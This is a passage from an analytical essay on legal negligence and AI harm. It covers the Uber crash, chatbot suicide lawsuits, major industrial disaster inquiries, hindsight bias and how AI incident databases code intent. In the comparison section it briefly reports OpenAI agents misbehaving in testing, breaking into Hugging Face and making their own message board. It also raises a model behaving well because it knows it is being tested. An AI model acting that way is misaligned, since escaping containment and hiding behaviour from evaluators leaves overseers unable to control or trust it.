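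Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a letter to the local prosecutor, Polk (2019) concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company.

The decision is easier to understand if she was looking for a crime, since criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that some safety drivers had not been properly vetted or trained, and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". The NTSB recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving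 mode over about eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's, so Miller was probably also counting minor damage or cars under manual control. His warning about the drivers was more relevant. Uber had little time to retrain them before the crash, though it could have stopped the tests more quickly. A prosecutor would have had to show that ignoring the email for five days was criminal.

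Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona law defines as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that there were "steps that Uber failed to take", according to NHPR. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

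A civil court could have found both Vasquez and Uber negligent, but it never had to decide because Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over chatbots have brought the question of a developer's negligence directly before judges. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to chatbots that play invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer.

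Garcia alleged that the founders knew the technology was dangerous, because Google had declined on safety grounds to release an earlier chatbot they had built there. According to her complaint, they left, founded their own company and offered a similar product to the public, including children. She said it lacked precautions such as age checks, a way to exclude sexual content and a way to report problems. She also objected to the company giving its characters human mannerisms, which she believed had made her son dependent on them.

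The company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. It also argued that product liability, the law on defective products, did not apply because the app was a service.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed most of the case to continue, including the negligence claim. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

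When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore made no finding on whether the founders had known of a danger, whether age checks would have been reasonable or whether the app had caused the boy's death. A jury might have decided those questions, but in January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms.

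### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it.

The Raines make unusually specific allegations about what OpenAI knew. They say that its automated monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. They say it lacked precautions such as age verification, parental controls and a mechanism that ends conversations about self-harm.

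If the figure of 377 is right, the flags resemble the recordings from Uber's cameras, because both companies collected signs of danger that hardly anyone acted on. It is debatable whether a company "knows" something that only its software has registered. If it does, ignoring the flags begins to look like recklessness. Even if it doesn't, failing to have a person review the most serious flags could still be negligent, provided such review was practical for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

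In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide before Adam's death. This shifts the accusation from carelessness towards intentional misconduct, which is harder to prove.

In its answer the following month, OpenAI denied causing the death and described what happened as "misuse" of the product. It said that Adam had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

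In AI safety, misuse usually implies a malicious actor, but a distressed teenager who ignores the terms of use is not malicious. A company that pleads misuse in a lawsuit is arguing that it shouldn't be liable for how the customer used its product. That defense depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the use, and a company whose product is popular with teenagers will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen some of them confiding in it. OpenAI's arguments about causation look stronger, since a court would have to decide whether a precaution such as ending the conversations would probably have changed what Adam did.

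### The lawsuits of 2026

Many more families and users have since sued OpenAI, as have state governments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, eight from state attorneys general and five from private claimants. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims. In California, many of the earlier private suits now form a single coordinated proceeding.

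The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four of the private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026) says three of them accuse OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports another case, filed in California by a Canadian mother whose daughter died.

The states instead accuse OpenAI mainly of claiming that its products were safe when they were not, which is closer to deception than to negligence. On that theory, a fairly careful company might be liable for overstating its products' safety, and a careless one might escape liability if it made no promises. But much of the evidence overlaps with the evidence for negligence. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states also allege that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, and that it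 rushed releases with too little testing. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### What lawsuits reveal and settlements hide

A claimant whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Journalists can do neither, so Business Insider had to rely on what seven people chose to tell it and the documents it could see, and nobody cross-examined its sources. In a case like the Raines', lawyers could ask for the original test plan, the results, the messages in which somebody shortened the schedule, and the records of what happened to the 377 flags. These would show whether OpenAI skipped a test, ran it and ignored the result, or did neither.

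Much of this material may never become public even if the case continues, because courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential. A settlement usually ends the process. It can be the right choice for a grieving family, who get compensation sooner and avoid a trial about their child's last months. But a settlement isn't an admission of negligence, and outsiders can't tell whether a company settled because it had been careless or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

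Uber's settlement kept less from the public than most settlements do because the NTSB was investigating the crash anyway. The public knows about the unwatched recordings and the 18 drivers who broke the phone rule because the agency requested and published the information. Federal law bars parties from introducing NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so in such a lawsuit Herzberg's family would have had to prove the same facts through their own witnesses and documents.

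No report of that kind accompanies the settlement in Garcia's case. The public still doesn't know what tests Character Technologies ran before it opened the app to teenagers, or what its founders understood about the danger.

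## What industrial disaster inquiries found about missing precautions

After a large disaster, governments often appoint an inquiry that can demand documents, question witnesses and publish its findings whether or not any lawsuits are settled. Most inquiries don't rule on negligence, but they usually establish the facts a court would need to do so: who knew about the hazard and when, which precautions were available and what they would have cost, why nobody took them, and who was responsible.

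The four inquiries below examined the loss of a space shuttle, an oil well blowout, a nuclear meltdown and two airliner crashes. These cases are famous partly because investigators found much to criticise, so they can't show what share of disasters carelessness causes.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), better known as the Rogers Commission, traced the problem to the 1970s.

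In 1977, Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the joint opened under load, although the engineers had designed it to close. Thiokol didn't expect this to cause much trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disagreed and wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", but the commission found no reply to either memo.

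In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part. Officials waived the rule in March 1983, days before the next launch.

Meanwhile, gas had begun to erode the primary rings in flight, which the designers had never expected. Thiokol calculated that the erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA relied on that 5% margin to keep flying. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until somebody had resolved the problem or justified going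 ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know the constraint existed.

The rings sealed less well in the cold. After a launch in January 1985 with the joints at 53°F, engineers found black soot behind a primary ring. Thiokol then tested how well a compressed ring sprang back. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure in one of the main joints could mean "loss of human life".

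A proper redesign would have taken years, but a colleague of Boisjoly's recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings as a quick improvement. The larger rings didn't suit some of the factory-assembled joints. When a commissioner asked why Thiokol hadn't used the larger rings only in the other joints, the colleague answered that some people feared mixing up two nearly identical sizes.

The simplest precaution was to wait for a warmer day. NASA had already postponed the launch from January 27 because of crosswinds. That evening, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. The Rogers Commission heard that a senior Marshall engineer said he was "appalled" by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy disputed the data and reportedly complained that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked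 for a break, during which one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. He later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove a booster was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove the booster would fail and couldn't.

The managers had looked only at flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred at both high and low temperatures. A graph that included the undamaged flights, which someone could have drawn in an afternoon, would have shown a very different pattern. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was well under 1%.

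The Challenger commission blamed Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves and Thiokol's managers for reversing their advice to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. In law, going ahead despite knowing about the hazard could amount to recklessness, while failing to learn of it could amount only to negligence.

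### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well.

Blowouts were a known danger of drilling, and Carl Barbier, the federal judge who tried the civil case, found that BP knew this well was especially prone to one. On the evening of the blowout, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check whether the cement would hold back the oil and gas. The readings showed that it wouldn't, but BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on.

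The crew of the Deepwater Horizon could have stopped to investigate, though the rig cost roughly $1 million a day to run. BP had also sent home technicians who were ready to test the cement with instruments. Congressional investigators estimated that the test would have cost about $128,000. It might have missed the fault, but it would have cost a tiny fraction of what a blowout does.

Investigators disagreed about why people took these risks. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the national commission President Obama appointed, said in November 2010 that his team had found nobody who consciously put money ahead of safety. Barbier later heard the evidence in court and blamed "profit-driven decisions", as Breslow (2014) reports in *Judge: BP Acted with “Gross Negligence” in Gulf Oil Spill*. Many of BP's choices saved time, but people who are behind schedule can talk themselves into a shortcut without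 ever weighing the savings against the danger.

The Oil Spill Commission concluded that the risk had been "both unreasonably large and avoidable", according to Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011). It blamed mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, but rejected the idea that the blowout came from "aberrational decisions made by rogue industry or government officials", according to The Times-Picayune's *Systemic Management Problems Led to BP Oil Spill*. Its co-chair William Reilly had wondered whether one company had blundered or the whole industry was complacent. He reasoned that Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies in almost every ocean, so their failings pointed to a "system-wide problem" (University of Alaska Anchorage, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*, 2011).

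In 2014, Judge Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled that BP's "gross negligence" and "willful misconduct" caused the Gulf oil spill. He called BP's conduct reckless and that of Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and assigned 67% of the blame to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, according to Courthouse News. BP replied that gross negligence was "a very high bar" that the evidence had not met, according to ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*.

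BP's maximum federal penalty was $1,100 a barrel for simple negligence and $4,300 for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge finds BP E&P negligent in Macondo crude oil spill*. The more serious finding could therefore cost BP another $3.2 billion for every million barrels spilled.

The court and the commission could both be right, because a company can be reckless in an industry that is generally complacent. Neither the industry nor its regulator was a defendant, so Barbier assigned them no share of the fault.

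### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its operators could no longer cool the reactors, and three melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a disaster.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, chairman of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which Japan's parliament set up, called the meltdown "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could black out the plant, and they also knew that losing the seawater pumps could damage the reactor cores, according to ABC News' *Japan Investigation Finds Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Man-Made'* (2012). In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7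 metres, but it had prepared for one of about six metres.

A sea wall high enough to stop the Fukushima tsunami would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and taken years to build. Watertight rooms and backup generators on higher ground would have been cheaper. But TEPCO, the regulators and the government took no measures against the risk that a large tsunami would cause a complete power failure (Mother Jones, *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal*, 2012). The parliamentary commission concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had deliberately put off decisions (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). It blamed collusion between the company and its regulators.

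TEPCO and the commission also disagreed about the physical cause. TEPCO's report concentrated on the tsunami, but the commission suspected that the earthquake had already done serious damage, according to Scientific American. If the commission was right, higher seawalls would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

In the English edition of the report, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. He added that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same jobs. That is close to a structural explanation, and it fits poorly with the commission's evidence that particular people had postponed particular decisions.

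In 2019, a Tokyo criminal court took a narrower view of what TEPCO's leaders should have foreseen and acquitted three former executives of professional negligence. The judges thought that only shutting the plant down beforehand would have been sure to prevent the meltdown, and that the tsunami forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige the executives to do that. Their reasoning depended as much on the burden of a shutdown as on the reliability of the forecast. The same forecast might have been reliable enough to justify a less burdensome precaution, such as buying watertight doors.

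### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors on the fuselage, and when that sensor gave wrong readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

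In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds, and it removed references to MCAS from their manuals.

The missing precautions included comparing the two sensors, which Boeing did after the crashes, and training pilots to recognise the fault. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. Pressure to catch up with a rival Airbus model also pushed Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

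The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned about it. A mechanic had also fitted a faulty second-hand sensor, and investigators rejected his photographs of the repair because they showed a different aircraft.

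After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the plane. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX accidents blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report and that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Boeing and the FAA argued that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

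### Carelessness, gradual acceptance and inevitability

Each inquiry found a known hazard and a precaution that somebody could have taken, which together make up most of a negligence case. Two sociologists have offered explanations that depend less on carelessness.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had set out to explain how they could knowingly break them. She called what happened the "normalization of deviance". Engineers see something the design doesn't allow, such as a scorched O-ring, analyse it and conclude that the system can tolerate it. They then expect scorched rings, so only a worse one gets their attention, and they compare it with the last one instead of with the original design. Each step seems reasonable to the people taking it, and nobody ever decides to accept the whole risk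 at once.

Much of the commission's evidence supports her. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, testified that the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The project therefore didn't log it, and the reports that should have alerted Aldrich never reached him. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because each harmless flight became an argument for lowering the standard a little.

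But some people did break rules. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and managers at Marshall didn't. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system although nobody had solved it. He told the commission's chairman that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

The managers could still have been negligent even if Vaughan's explanation is right, because following an organisation's rules isn't reasonable care if a careful organisation would have had better ones. Her account does weaken the charge of recklessness, since people who have persuaded themselves that a risk is acceptable may no longer be aware that it is unjustifiable. This argument is stronger for Marshall's managers than for Lund, who had Boisjoly's written warning and had himself presented the advice not to launch.

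Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) makes the more radical claim that some systems will have serious accidents whatever care people take, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or even follow at the time, and one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small failures combined and the operators misread their instruments. He distinguished such "system accidents" from those in which one component fails and the consequences follow predictably.

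The three explanations fit the four disasters unevenly:

| Disaster | Negligence | Normalization of deviance | Normal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Good fit: years of warnings, and delay was possible | Best example: NASA accepted more and more damage | Poor fit: one known part failed |
| Deepwater Horizon | Good fit, with recklessness at BP according to the court | Partial fit: shortcuts were common in the industry | Partial fit: the crew misread a confusing test |
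| Fukushima | Good fit on the commission's account, though a criminal court acquitted | Partial fit: repeated postponement made inaction routine | Poor fit for the blackout, better for what followed |
| 737 MAX | Good fit, especially after the first crash | Weak fit: few warnings in service before the first crash | Partial fit: software, sensor and alarms overwhelmed the pilots |

None of the four is a clear case of Perrow's kind of accident. The 737 MAX comes closest, since the pilots had only minutes to make sense of several conflicting alarms. But engineers plan for faulty sensors, and Boeing could have compared the sensor's readings with those from the one on the other side. Challenger contains a small example of the unforeseen interactions that interested Perrow. To make sure the O-rings would seal, technicians blew air into each joint, using higher pressures on later flights. The air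 made holes in the protective putty, and the holes directed hot gas onto the rings. NASA found a problem with the main joints on only one of nine flights at the lower pressures, but on more than half at the highest pressure. This interaction was no longer unforeseen by 1986, because both Thiokol and NASA knew that the test was making the damage worse.

Perrow's defenders can fairly reply that investigators who look for human error will always find some. His claim is also about how often a type of system fails over many years, so one preventable disaster can't refute it. But someone can still be to blame for an inevitable accident, because a company that knows care can't make its system safe has one precaution left, which is to not build it. Perrow himself thought society should abandon nuclear power because its accidents were both unavoidable and catastrophic.

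### How hindsight affects findings of fault

All four inquiries began after the investigators knew what had gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how such knowledge affects judgments of negligence. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a city with a drawbridge. In winter, when no boats used the river, ice or debris might pile up under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under a simple version of the Hand formula, hiring an operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year.

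Kamin and Rachlinski assigned the students at random to three groups, which heard almost identical evidence from the same six witnesses:

- The foresight group sat in on a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Six of 25 students, or 24%, said yes.
- The hindsight group heard a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had blocked the river, and the flood had damaged a bakery. Fifteen of 26 students, or 58%, held the city liable.
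- The third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and told them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. Fourteen of 25 students, or 56%, held the city liable.

Most people who knew about the flood therefore condemned a decision that three-quarters of the foresight group would have made. They also gave higher estimates of how likely a flood had been. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the verdicts against the city came from knowing the outcome. The judge's warning made almost no difference.

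The experiment has weaknesses. The students decided without discussing the case as a jury would. They weren't told about the plaintiff's burden of proof, which might have made them more cautious. People are also more inclined to blame somebody at a trial than in a planning meeting, although Kamin and Rachlinski point out that real courts have the same problem. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match. Professional judges seem to be vulnerable to hindsight bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges who knew that harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

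The 24% isn't necessarily the right answer either. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that people might underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, as Feynman thought NASA had. Successful launches had made the O-rings look safer than they were, and the explosion then made the danger look more obvious.

An inquiry can guard against hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote before the disaster, such as Boisjoly's memo and TEPCO's tsunami calculation. The second 737 MAX crash is an unusually strong case because the FAA made its estimate of further crashes after the first crash but before the second.

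Documents don't completely remove the problem, because investigators choose which ones to read. A large engineering project produces many warnings, most of them about parts that never fail. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Rogers Commission that people had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. Judging him fairly would require knowing how many equally alarming memos about other parts turned out to be wrong.

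It would be a mistake to ignore the outcome altogether. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an accident can be evidence of how risky a decision was. In the power-network example, which uses invented numbers, skipping the standard test doubled the chance of a blackout. Suppose investigators initially think the company was equally likely to have run the test or skipped it. After a blackout, they should raise the probability that it skipped the test from one half to two-thirds. That inference is reasonable but fairly weak, and the company's test records would be much better evidence of whether it ran the test.

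### How well the comparison carries over to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI developers with NASA. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people at OpenAI responded to alerts in a way that resembles how Marshall handled the O-rings. They saw agents misbehave, made partial repairs and resumed testing. But the break-in came about seven weeks after they first saw the misbehavior, while the Challenger explosion came more than eight years after Thiokol's water test. Seven weeks is very little time for a deviation to become normal, so OpenAI's staff may simply have misjudged the danger or been in a hurry.

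AI developers have far fewer settled engineering standards than rocket builders. Ray could object that the joint violated accepted practice for O-rings, but an engineer who objects to the containment around an AI agent often has no such rule to cite. A court can still find negligence without a detailed standard. Barbier found BP grossly negligent even though neither the regulations nor the industry's written procedures explained how to run or interpret the pressure test at Macondo.

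Disagreement about what a test result means is a harder problem. Experts agreed afterwards that the pressure readings at Macondo had indicated a leak. AI specialists might still disagree after a disaster, especially if the model could recognise that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. A developer could then say it saw nothing alarming, and an investigator might be unable to prove otherwise. But ignorance isn't always a good excuse, because engineers who don't understand a critical part have a reason to delay. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, and criticised both for this.

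The lack of an independent investigator is probably the bigger obstacle. The House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX, obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen official interviews. What the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. The NTSB could investigate Uber because the AI system was driving a car. If an AI agent caused a regional blackout, electricity regulators would presumably investigate, but they know much more about power lines than about how a developer tests its models.

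After the Challenger disaster, salvage crews had to search the Atlantic for pieces of the booster, and nobody could repeat the launch to see what happened. Investigators of an AI disaster would have an advantage, because a developer that has kept the model, its inputs and its logs can run the same situation many times to find out how often the model fails, but somebody has to make sure that the developer keeps them.

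Perrow's theory may also fit advanced AI better than it fits these four disasters. The message board that OpenAI's agents made for themselves is the kind of interaction that nobody designs and few people would predict. Agents also work much faster than their supervisors can read. But developers can partly control how tightly the system is coupled. They can limit how many agents work together, or require a person's approval before agents do anything irreversible. Those precautions slow the work, just as waiting for a warmer morning would have delayed the Challenger launch in 1986.

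## What AI incident databases record about care

Official inquiries examine a few disasters in depth, while AI incident databases cover thousands of mostly smaller events, usually in no more detail than a journalist could find. Most of these records don't show how careful the company involved had been, partly because outsiders rarely have that information and partly because the databases have no field for it. With that information, researchers could estimate how many of the harms reasonable care would have prevented.

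### From a news report to a coded incident

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in 2020, collects alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to find AI incidents in the news. In the spring of 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes controversies as well as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects what people report and investigate. A skipped test that hurts nobody would rarely qualify for any of these three collections.

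Suppose engineers really did skip a standard test, as in version B of the power-network disaster, and two hundred people died. Newspapers would report the deaths, the AI agent's part in them and whatever the company chose to say. Someone would submit a few of these articles to the AI Incident Database through a web form. An editor would check them, group them under one incident and record the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Later, a researcher or a language model would read the articles and assign categories.

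The skipped test could go unrecorded for two reasons. Reporters would learn of it only if an engineer talked or a court released documents. Even if an article mentioned it, the person coding the incident would have no category for it, because the categories cover matters such as the sector, the type of harm and the stage at which the incident occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that this high-level information is enough to identify trends, but that developers and deployers are the ones who can collect comprehensive data about their own systems.

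The database can also miss evidence that appears late. By March 2026 it had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. But evidence about care often takes months to appear. The emails in which OpenAI employees warned about unmonitored tests became public about two months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An article about such evidence helps only if somebody attaches it to the right incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this step.

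*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes an earlier scheme with a field called "agency", which could be accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious, and a field for whether the failure was preventable. The paper did not use these distinctions when it reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database. It found some malicious intent in eight and inferred that most AI incidents happen by accident, so any negligent cases were counted as accidents.

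### Harm that nobody clearly intended

The most careful attempt to explain how these harms come about is by Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It names six mechanisms, the first three intentional and the rest unintentional:

- Harm by design: a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images.
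- Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose.
- Attacks: hackers interfere with a system, and its behaviour then hurts somebody.
- AI failure: a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- Failure of human oversight: the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes.
- Integration harm: a system works as intended but does damage because of the setting in which somebody uses it.

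Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism.

That figure doesn't show how many of the 89 a careful company would have avoided. Hoffmann reasons that if a system failed while people were using it as instructed, either the existing tests and safeguards aren't good enough or the company didn't apply them properly. These two explanations correspond roughly to versions A and B of the blackout.

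In one of Hoffmann's examples, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. The algorithm mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the errors affected more than 19% of the people in the programme. Recipients kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The label "AI failure" fits the fault in the code, but a lawyer would be at least as interested in the complaints.

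Another example comes from an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had paid somebody else to sit the test, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions. Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight and thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much. That may explain why each reviewer accepted the software's results, but it is a poor excuse for the organisation. Calculating the overall rate would have taken almost no effort, and anyone who did it would have seen that something was wrong.

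Hoffmann acknowledges this gap in the report, which describes intent as a spectrum with many incidents between the clearly intended and the truly unforeseeable. Some result from negligence and some even from "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Classifying them confidently requires knowing how the company made its decisions, which outsiders generally don't know. Hoffmann therefore treats unclear cases as unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise.

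This rule mostly affects the line between harm by design and integration harm. Starbucks, for example, introduced scheduling software that left workers with constantly changing shifts and unpredictable incomes. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause them hardship, so the case counts as integration harm. The label is fair to Starbucks, but it doesn't show whether managers had reason to expect the problem or could easily have asked the staff beforehand.

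In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one, and the report's chart shows those cases separately. If the chart had also shown cases of possible negligence separately, readers could at least have seen how many there were.

The MIT scheme, which defines intent by whether somebody expected the outcome, has a similar effect on a larger scale. In a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, 988 incidents carried its labels, which software had assigned automatically:

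| Question | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Was the outcome intentional? | 560 unintentional, 416 intentional, 12 other |
| What was the main cause? | 699 AI, 281 human, 8 other |
| When did it occur? | 958 after deployment, 22 before, 8 other |

The 560 incidents would include versions A and B of the blackout, and perhaps version C. The other two rows can also hide the engineers' mistake, because a coder who reads that an AI agent disabled the safety limits will probably enter "AI" and "after deployment". Only 22 incidents are labeled with the period when developers do most of their testing.

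In a November 2026 copy of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, about half of all reported incidents are labeled intentional, up from 42% in July. The increase could have causes other than more careful developers or more malicious users. Making deepfake videos, which is usually deliberate, is now the system purpose with the most incidents, and the tracker's team had also planned to relabel the whole database with a newer model.

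### What agreement between coders proves

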